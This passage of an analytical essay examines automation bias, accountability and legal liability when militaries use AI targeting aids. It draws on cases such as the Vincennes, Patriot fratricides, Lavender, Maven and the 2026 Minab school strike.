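In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less than half as likely to accept a mistaken recommendation and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026).

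These results are encouraging, but the cadets differed from the public in more ways than their AI training. They had passed a selective admissions process, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject than those who ignored the invitation. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure how well attention holds up after six hours of reviewing targets.

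Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel challenged the idea that automation bias is the main danger. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting aid for the experiments, which they reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from a single study, but says legal scholars have often assumed automation bias without testing for it.

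The experiment compares how people respond to advice from software and from humans, so it cannot show on its own whether a person is a good safeguard. Someone who approves too many strikes on the advice of software would still count as averse to the algorithm if they approved even more on the advice of colleagues. To find out how well people work as safeguards, researchers would also have to measure how many wrong targets they reject. The explanations made people more willing to follow the software, which is useful if the recommendation is right and dangerous if a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong one.

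Research outside the military helps explain why the results differ. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. The other four all used experts on tasks suited to their work, and the bias was much weaker in some other studies with experts and realistic tasks. Expertise and a stake in the outcome therefore seem to protect people from automation bias, and most targeting analysts have both. But a command that rewards speed, or judges an aid by how much people use it, gives analysts a reason to check the aid's output less.

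A reliable aid can also make its users worse at catching errors. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Better software does not remove this problem, because the remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot.

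### Vincennes, Patriot and Lavender

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had better information from the computer than they acted on, though some writers cite this as a case of people trusting a computer too much. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian code while crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter.

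The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The ship's large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings under pressure. The case supports the use of decision aids, since closer attention to the machine's data might have saved the passengers. It also shows that correct data is of little use if people cannot easily read it in time.

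On March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system made the same mistake.

A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes, including a failure of the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. It also noted that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 a Pentagon science panel similarly concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach could make sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew has only seconds to respond. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, so even a small rate of mistaken identification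 was dangerous. The crews' trust came partly from their training, so it would be unfair to treat it simply as a personal failing.

Israel's Lavender system is the most disputed case. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90 percent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was male.

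The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

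If the officers' account is accurate, the mistake was the decision to accept a known error rate and allow so little time for review. Automation bias is not quite the right name for this. An officer whose superiors have approved the list in advance may distrust the machine and still pass on its targets, because checking them is no longer part of the job. Training in critical thinking would do little for that officer.

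### How review time affects errors

The number of wrong targets approved can depend heavily on human review, even when the software is the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aid nominates 1,000 targets and 30 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors let three through, while reviewers who catch 30 percent let 21 through.

Careful review takes a lot of staff time. One person would need 5.6 hours to review the 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each, and 167 hours at ten minutes each, which is about one long shift for a team of 20. Ten minutes would not guarantee a 90 percent catch rate, particularly if reviewers see only the evidence that the software selected. But in 20 seconds they could hardly do more than confirm that a nomination looks plausible.

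Better software can make the overall result worse if reviewers check its output less carefully. For example, if an update cuts the software's errors from 30 to 15 in 1,000 nominations, but reviewers come to trust it and catch 30 percent of errors instead of 90 percent, they let through ten or eleven errors instead of three. Testing the software alone would show the improvement but not the extra errors that reviewers let through.

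Judging by the actual strike numbers from Iran, careful review is sometimes feasible. At an average of about 340 strikes a day, spending ten minutes on each target would take 57 hours, which seven or eight analysts could cover in a normal shift. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take about 21 analysts, and 5,000 would take more than 100. Reviewers must also consider nominations that never lead to a strike, and a moving target may disappear within ten minutes. For fixed targets such as buildings, however, hurried review largely results from commanders' choices about staffing and pace, which individual analysts cannot change.

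### Whether aids reduce mistakes

Human analysts also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between an aided team and an unaided one. Stanley said that people who stare at screens for 16 hours a day get tired and distracted and miss things. Manson reports that early Maven software detected people in video whom human screeners had missed. Maven can also show commanders where friendly forces and civilians are. If that information is accurate and current, it could prevent attacks that a team working from separate systems might have approved.

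Software that detects more objects does not necessarily reduce wrongful attacks. In October 2019, during the US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from work. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, nobody correctly identified the people in the vehicle that Maven had detected.

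Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation. Deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.4 to 0.5.

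These figures do not prove that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. The figures are still evidence against any claim that AI made the Somali campaign visibly safer, although the software of 2017 was far less capable than today's. To measure Maven's effect properly, the Pentagon would have to compare similar strikes planned with and without it and publish how many hit the wrong target.

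Better records are a smaller benefit, but easier to achieve. Unlike the medics who gave out pyridostigmine in the Gulf War, software that people log in to can automatically save each nomination, the evidence on the screen, the approver's name and the time between opening a file and clicking "accept". An investigator could then tell a ten-minute review from a 20-second one. This helps only if the military keeps the logs and lets someone outside the chain of command examine them. Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi's complaint that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which leaves outsiders with too few cases to judge its role in civilian harm.

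Even an aid that never misidentified a target would change the decisions commanders face. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require commanders to attack them all, and armies have often attacked fewer because they lacked the time or staff to find more. Shereshevsky contrasts a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. With that many targets, a hostile army may attack far more of them and cause much greater destruction without breaking the law. This part of his argument is theoretical, and he notes that armies might have destroyed just as much without AI. Faster checking would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who confirms that a target is lawful has not decided whether attacking it is worth the harm.

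## Who answers in law when an AI-aided strike is wrong

Suppose an army orders its analysts to use an AI targeting aid, and the aid labels a bus depot as an enemy fuel store. An analyst who has 20 seconds to review each target approves the depot as a target. A commander authorises the strike, which kills 30 displaced people sleeping there. The company that built the aid had warned that the aid often confuses depots with fuel stores in old satellite images. A senior official put it into service anyway and did not pass on the warning.

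The analyst, the commander, the official, the company and the state could each be responsible, but under different legal tests. There is little case law. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

### When a mistake is a war crime

Killing civilians by mistake is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person who does not want civilians to die still meets this test if they know that the deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The analyst and the commander wanted to destroy fuel, and neither knew that people were sleeping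 in the depot. Under Article 32, an honest mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

Some courts have accepted recklessness, a lower standard. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty applies this word to anyone who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed that reading in cases over attacks on Sarajevo and Dubrovnik. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such rulings make recklessness enough for war crimes in general.

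The dispute matters most for people who know about a fault. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but deploys it under pressure for results. The weapon then destroys a school. The general could be guilty under the recklessness standard, but under Article 30 a prosecutor would have to prove that the general was close to certain the weapon would hit civilians.

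Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, points out that the law almost always defines these crimes by the attacker's conduct, not by the result, so the number of deaths does not settle the question either. A court would ask what the commander knew and intended when ordering the attack on the depot.

The United States has ratified neither treaty, so an American soldier would most likely face a court-martial. American military law can punish carelessness as well as intent. Involuntary manslaughter requires culpable negligence, and simple neglect can be enough for dereliction of duty. But the military seldom brings such charges after a mistaken strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and the military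 disciplined 16 people administratively. A 2021 strike killed ten civilians, and the military punished nobody.

### The operator

The analyst would probably not be guilty of a war crime, because they honestly believed the depot was a fuel store. A dereliction charge would depend on the analyst's duty. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the army's procedure gave the analyst 20 seconds and one old image, an analyst who followed it could argue that nothing more was feasible. That defence would fail if the image plainly showed washing lines and children.

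A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any person of ordinary sense would recognise as illegal. American courts applied this standard to Lieutenant William Calley, who said he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Similarly, under the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

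This duty to refuse gives the people in the depot almost no protection. An order to use a targeting aid is not manifestly unlawful, since the aid may be right most of the time. An order to bomb a fuel store is lawful, and the analyst cannot see that the label is wrong. An order to approve every nomination without looking would come much closer to being manifestly unlawful, because obeying it would mean ignoring the duty to verify.

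An analyst who merely has doubts could be court-martialed for disobedience for refusing to use the aid, or investigated for using it if a strike goes wrong. Khyati Singh warns in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that operators may answer for outcomes "they could not realistically predict or prevent". She proposes asking whether the operator could explain the recommendation, had time to assess it and was really free to reject it. The analyst in the depot case lacked at least the time to assess it. Singh proposes these questions as tests of meaningful human control, but a court could also use them to decide how much blame an operator deserves.

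### The approving commander

Courts judge a commander's decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard to General Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not pursue him, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him. The Yugoslav tribunal later asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

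Under this test, the commander in the depot case must have had a good reason to trust the aid. A high confidence score is not enough, because the software calculates it and it may not match the real chance of being right unless testers have checked it against results in similar conditions. A reasonable commander would also ask how old the image was and whether anyone had confirmed the target from another source. But a commander who asked and received reassuring answers would probably pass the test, even if the answers were wrong.

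A commander may also have very little time to ask questions. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. Neither the commander nor the legal officer has helped to build or review the software, and the commander has to ask over the radio whether to apply Australia's standard or the ally's. Some haste may be unavoidable when the target is moving, but a commander who allowed only 90 seconds for a fixed target such as a depot would need a better reason.

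Failing the reasonable commander test can show that an attack was unlawful, but it does not by itself make the commander a war criminal. The Rome Statute generally does not punish commanders for negligence in choosing a target.

Negligence matters more under command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Two treaties set slightly different standards for what the commander must have known. Additional Protocol I requires that the commander knew of the crime or had information that should have led them to recognize it. The Rome Statute covers a commander who "should have known", which makes it harder to avoid liability by not asking.

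Neither version fits the depot strike, because both require a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there is no such crime for the commander to answer for, however poor the supervision was. The aid cannot count as the subordinate, because software cannot commit a crime. An American prosecutor could instead charge the commander with dereliction of duty, which does not depend on a subordinate's guilt.

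### What policies mean by human judgement

Military policies on AI could make the commander's duty clearer by stating how much judgement a person must exercise. The main American, British and NATO policies use similar phrases:

- The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
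- Britain's main policy on military AI, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". A related British document speaks of "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context.
- NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and say that clear human responsibility must apply.

The American directive is mainly about how engineers design weapons, the British policy is about supervision, and the NATO one links judgement directly to responsibility. The American directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so an aid that only nominates targets could fall outside it, even though its mistakes can kill as many people as a weapon's. The British policy covers AI across defence, so it applies more clearly to decision aids.

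All three rely on the word "appropriate" without giving a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities when it reissued the directive. Some vagueness may be justified, since a crew facing an incoming missile cannot spend ten minutes reviewing it. But The Cove's article shows that a commander in a coalition may not know which standard applies until the decision is already urgent. Forty-two states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

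Congress has considered turning the American phrase into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's 2026 defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill does not define those levels. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such a law would extend the duty to decision aids, but a court would still have to decide whether 20 seconds was appropriate.

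### The officials who imposed the tool

The senior official in the depot case knew more than the analyst or the commander, but took no part in the strike. A prosecutor would probably have to treat the official as an accomplice. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is normally liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other international courts have required only that the person knew their help assisted a crime. Both rules require that somebody committed a crime, so the analyst's honest mistake also protects the official.

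Suppose the aid wrongly identifies 3 percent of targets, and the official expects the army to use it for 1,000 strikes without much checking. The official cannot know that the depot strike will go wrong, but can be practically certain that some strikes will. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty counts as knowledge of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The difficulty is that every army knows some of its strikes will go wrong, with or without AI. Courts would probably look for knowledge about a particular attack or type of target, so the company's warning about depots is much stronger evidence against the official than a general error rate.

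In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. That shows awareness of a general danger, but not that anyone accepted a known risk to a particular group of civilians.

The official could also argue that if analysts would have made more mistakes without the aid, delaying it would also have led to deaths. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a Pentagon research centre, Filler argues that commanders are not blameless if they refuse an AI system that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. This is a fair defence of using the aid, but not of hiding its known weakness from the people who had to check its output.

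The warning should have come up in the legal review of the aid. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that Israel has not ratified the protocol either. States that accept the rule can still disagree about whether a decision aid is a means or method of warfare.

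A review before purchase may also become outdated, since analysts could end up working with a different model from the one lawyers approved. The Cove's article proposes a new review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. That would be hard to do while meeting the Pentagon's aim of giving users new models within 30 days of release.

Bo raises the possibility that reviewers could be criminally responsible for approving an unlawful system. This liability would give them a reason to take warnings seriously, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the required state of mind and link the review to a particular strike.

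### The developer

Coco explains that someone can aid a crime from a great distance and long before it happens, so an engineer who deliberately trained a decision aid to label shelters as barracks could be guilty. The company in the depot case did not intend any harm and disclosed the fault, so a criminal case against its staff would be very weak.

If the victims' families sued the company, it would raise the government contractor defence from Boyle v. United Technologies, which protects a supplier that met approved specifications and disclosed known dangers. The company reported the depot problem. If it had hidden the test results, it would lose the defence.

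The defence may apply less clearly to AI than to a helicopter hatch. The Pentagon might specify that an aid must find 95 percent of fuel stores without approving how the model finds them. The mistake might also come from an updated model that no official examined in detail. A court could then decide that the company made the design choice.

Foreign civilians face a further obstacle to suing. Families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that the law imposes no duty of care towards people the military attacks in an authorised wartime operation, even by mistake. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in Hencely v. Fluor may have weakened the protection for companies, but mainly where the government neither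 required nor authorised what the contractor did.

Crootof says military contractors are indemnified from product liability, leaving taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians to bear the consequences of defects. The protection is not quite that complete under Boyle and Hencely. But her point about incentives is still sound, because a company that expects few successful lawsuits has less financial reason to look for rare errors.

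### The state

The case against the state is simpler because it does not depend on one person's guilt. International law attributes the acts of soldiers and officials to their state, even when they exceed their orders. If the depot strike broke the laws of war, the state owes reparation.

International lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians, so the duty to take precautions is a more promising basis for a claim against the state. The state, through its official, knew that the aid confused depots with fuel stores, and it could have warned its analysts or required newer images. The analyst and the commander can say that nobody told them, but the state cannot use its own failure to tell them as a defence.

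Making the state pay is difficult. International courts need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and American courts are mostly closed to victims of US strikes abroad. After US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, saying the government had wrongly linked them to terrorism. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the decision to attack a political question.

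The United States has sometimes paid without admitting legal responsibility. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655. In 1999 an American aircraft that had been given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States paid $4.5 million for the three people killed and those injured, and $28 million for the building. In both cases a government pressed the claim. The families in the depot might have no government willing to press a claim, or only one at war with the state that bombed them.

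### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can control and predict it. If the machine changes its own rules through experience, its maker and user lose some of that control, so blaming them becomes unfair, but the machine cannot be blamed instead.

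Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone. The programmer may have warned of the weapon's limits, the commander cannot predict its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

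This argument does not fit AI decision aids exactly, because a person approves every strike. But that person's approval fills the gap only if they use real judgement. The law mostly requires the same person to have known and acted, but in the depot case the analyst acted without knowledge, and the official who had it did not choose the target.

Mistaken strikes left similar gaps in responsibility before AI. A committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal on the bombing of the Chinese embassy. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders were not criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six, but nobody faced a criminal trial. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that AI should worry us only if it makes such gaps larger. Bo replies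 that the existing gap is no reason to accept another one, and that AI involves more people and more stages, so responsibility can be lost at more points.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about blame falling on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. Bo cites her finding that investigators kept focusing on the pilot as automation took over more of the flying.

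A self-driving car case shows how legal blame can fall on the operator. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at a phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Still, Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and a lapse in attention was predictable.

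Both theories could be right about the depot. The families might see nobody found guilty of a crime, while the army quietly reprimanded the analyst for approving a bad target and the official kept the same job.

Filler blames the gap in responsibility on institutions that fail to assign it, not on AI itself. He argues that software can record what information was available and which options people rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. He compares a commander to a ship's captain, who can lose command after a collision even if he was asleep when it happened. He also warns that senior leaders may claim ignorance to push accountability down to operators.

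Audit trails would help investigators, but they can also make a moral crumple zone worse, in which an operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The software would record that the analyst clicked "accept" after 20 seconds, but not automatically that the commander had demanded 180 reviews an hour or that the official had received a warning months earlier. The records would help identify the right person only if the army preserved staffing decisions, test reports and orders as carefully as clicks.

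Crootof, too, blames the institution. She writes that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so the problem was well known. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it eliminated the positions. If a military knows how to prevent a common error but dismantles its means of doing so, the last person to approve a target should not carry most of the blame.

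### Three proposals

Bo wants criminal law to adapt to systems in which many people share control. She expects prosecutors to focus less on who launched an attack and more on who failed to supervise or stop it. They would also have to ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk, rather than whether the accused wanted civilians to die. Under this approach, the official in the depot case could be prosecuted. Supervisors could also be prosecuted for failures that resulted from too little time or too few staff, so a fair version would have to consider what each person was able to do.

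Scharf and Bazzy propose treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to test and monitor it as if they were training a junior soldier, and could be liable for harm they should have foreseen. The proposal also covers developers and procurement officers, whom Scharf and Bazzy regard as commanders in practice. They also propose treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contribute to a risky system could be guilty as accessories. They reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault.

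Their main precedent is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014. He had supplied weapons for an attack on a village without taking part in it. The comparison is weak because Katanga helped a group of people with a common criminal purpose. Coco notes that the rule refers to a "group of persons", and he doubts that anyone can be an accessory when a machine has acted and no human has committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, judges also may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and the idea of a "digital subordinate" relies on one. States could change the treaty, but judges would have difficulty changing it on their own.

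Crootof accepts the strict requirements for proving war crimes and proposes compensation for accidents. Families in the depot would have to show that the strike harmed them, but not that anyone had a guilty mind. In this respect, the proposal resembles veterans' disability benefits. The United States can currently make condolence payments, but victims have no right to them.

Crootof's compensation proposal deals best with the most common kind of case, in which people are dead and nobody intended it. A fund could also publish its findings, which would reveal repeated errors that separate investigations might miss. But compensation would not punish an official who ignored a warning, and a rich military might treat the payments as a minor expense. Criminal law would still be necessary for people who knew of a specific danger and concealed or ignored it, and Bo's approach suits them better than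 the fiction that the AI is a subordinate.

### Whether an order to use the aid moves blame upward

An order to use the aid reduces the analyst's blame for mistakes that the order made hard to avoid, since the analyst did not choose the software, the old images or the 20-second limit. But the order does not excuse everything the analyst does with the aid. An analyst who sees children on the screen and still clicks "accept" is at fault, because nobody ordered the analyst to do that.

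The law gives only limited weight to the pressure on an analyst to work quickly. The defence of superior orders protects a soldier who reasonably obeys an order, but it does not cover general pressure of this kind. Duress under the Rome Statute requires a threat of death or serious injury, so the threat of a court-martial or a bad performance report does not qualify. A judge might still consider the pressure when deciding whether the analyst was negligent or when choosing a sentence.

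Each person's guilt depends on what that person knew and did, so blame that the analyst escapes does not automatically pass to a superior. The commander is more to blame for setting an impossible pace, and the official for hiding a warning. If the official had tested the aid honestly and the error had been new, the analyst might deserve no blame and the official very little.

An explicit order is useful to the person who receives it. After the Tarnak Farm bombing, the pilots' signed consent forms made it harder to blame the Air Force for their stimulants. A written order to use a targeting aid would make it easier to blame the military, because it would record who imposed the tool and on what terms. An analyst who uses the software only because the alternatives have disappeared has no such record. The analyst's best protection may be a written objection. If superiors read it and order the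 work to continue, they can no longer claim they didn't know about the problem.

### Brain interfaces

Criminal law normally requires a voluntary act. Coco notes that people are not liable for involuntary conduct, and a reflex or a seizure is the usual example. Many American states also define an act as a bodily movement. A soldier who fires a weapon through a brain interface may not move, so a court would have to decide whether a decoded brain signal counts as an act.

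If a soldier deliberately imagines pressing a button and the neural interface fires, that should count as a voluntary act. The soldier chose to fire, and it makes little moral difference whether they used a finger or the interface. But if the interface misreads an idle thought as a command, the soldier has not acted voluntarily. Proving which happened is difficult because the record might show only that the software detected a firing signal, and the soldier's own account would be the main evidence of a misreading.

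A reactive interface, which fires when the brain responds to a target before the soldier is aware of it, raises a harder problem because the soldier never decides to fire. Courts sometimes look for an earlier voluntary act instead. In a 1956 New York case, People v. Decina, a driver had a seizure and killed four children. The court allowed the prosecution because he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures. By the same reasoning, a soldier who switched on a reactive interface near civilians could be responsible for what followed. If a commander had ordered the soldier to switch it on, that order would be the more important earlier act.

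When electrical stimulation changes a soldier's judgement, the soldier still acts voluntarily, but the choice is harder to attribute to them. The closest existing rule is in the Rome Statute, which excuses a person whose intoxication destroyed their capacity to understand or control their conduct, unless they became intoxicated voluntarily while knowing or disregarding the risk that they would commit a crime. A soldier ordered to wear a stimulation headset could argue that the effect was involuntary, but no international court has decided whether electrical stimulation counts as intoxication.

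The rule would seldom help, because it requires the loss of a capacity, not just a change in judgement. Suppose stimulation makes an officer slightly more willing to take risks, and the officer approves a strike he or she would have rejected the day before. The officer still understood the decision and could have refused, so the law would treat it as fully the officer's own. Nobody could show what the officer would have decided without the stimulation.

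Filler argues that when a military deliberately reduces a soldier's capacity for judgement, responsibility shifts to the chain of command and finally to the state. This is persuasive as a moral claim, especially if the soldier could not refuse the device, but existing criminal law does not transfer responsibility automatically. A court could treat the soldier as an instrument of the commander's crime if the commander meant the stimulation to produce an unlawful killing. If the commander only wanted a more alert soldier, perhaps no one would be criminally liable, and the victims' best option would be a claim against the state.

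## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike resembles the invented depot case in several ways. A military database still listed the school as part of a naval base, US forces were using Maven, and officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. It is still unclear whether Maven helped cause the mistake.

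### The strike and the death toll

According to Just Security, the school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, and the IRGC's navy still used other buildings on the block. By 2016, a wall separated the school from the base, and satellite images from 2017 show a football pitch.

The physical evidence comes mainly from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises its findings. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the second striking the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which US forces use and Iran is not known to have ever owned. The mission concluded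 that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base.

Counts of the dead differ. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and seven parents. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that Iranian officials told a Geneva audience in March that 168 children had died, and Iranian state media added 14 adults. But in a statement from his office (OHCHR, 2026), the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, gave 168 as the reported total of pupils, teachers and others, so some reports may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The lower figures are better documented, because the prosecutor broke the total down by group and the monitoring organization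 Airwars published victims' names and ages.

### Why the school was still on the target list

American planners draw targets from a central database that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

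The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. Its age does not fully explain the mistake, because images from about 2019 should already have shown the wall and the football pitch. Either nobody looked closely or nobody with authority over the entry acted on what the images showed.

Planners develop targets on a software platform that displays alerts about old intelligence. In the most damaging allegation, three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources believed that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has not published the evidence that would confirm or refute their account. If it is true, the strike cannot be blamed only on unconnected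 databases, because these warnings reached people who could have acted on them.

Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reviewed its targets before the war. It is unclear whether the command also requested vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

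Planners could have done a basic check. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists could identify the school from public sources alone. Planners also had more time than a crew chasing a moving vehicle, because the school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war.

### Cuts to civilian protection

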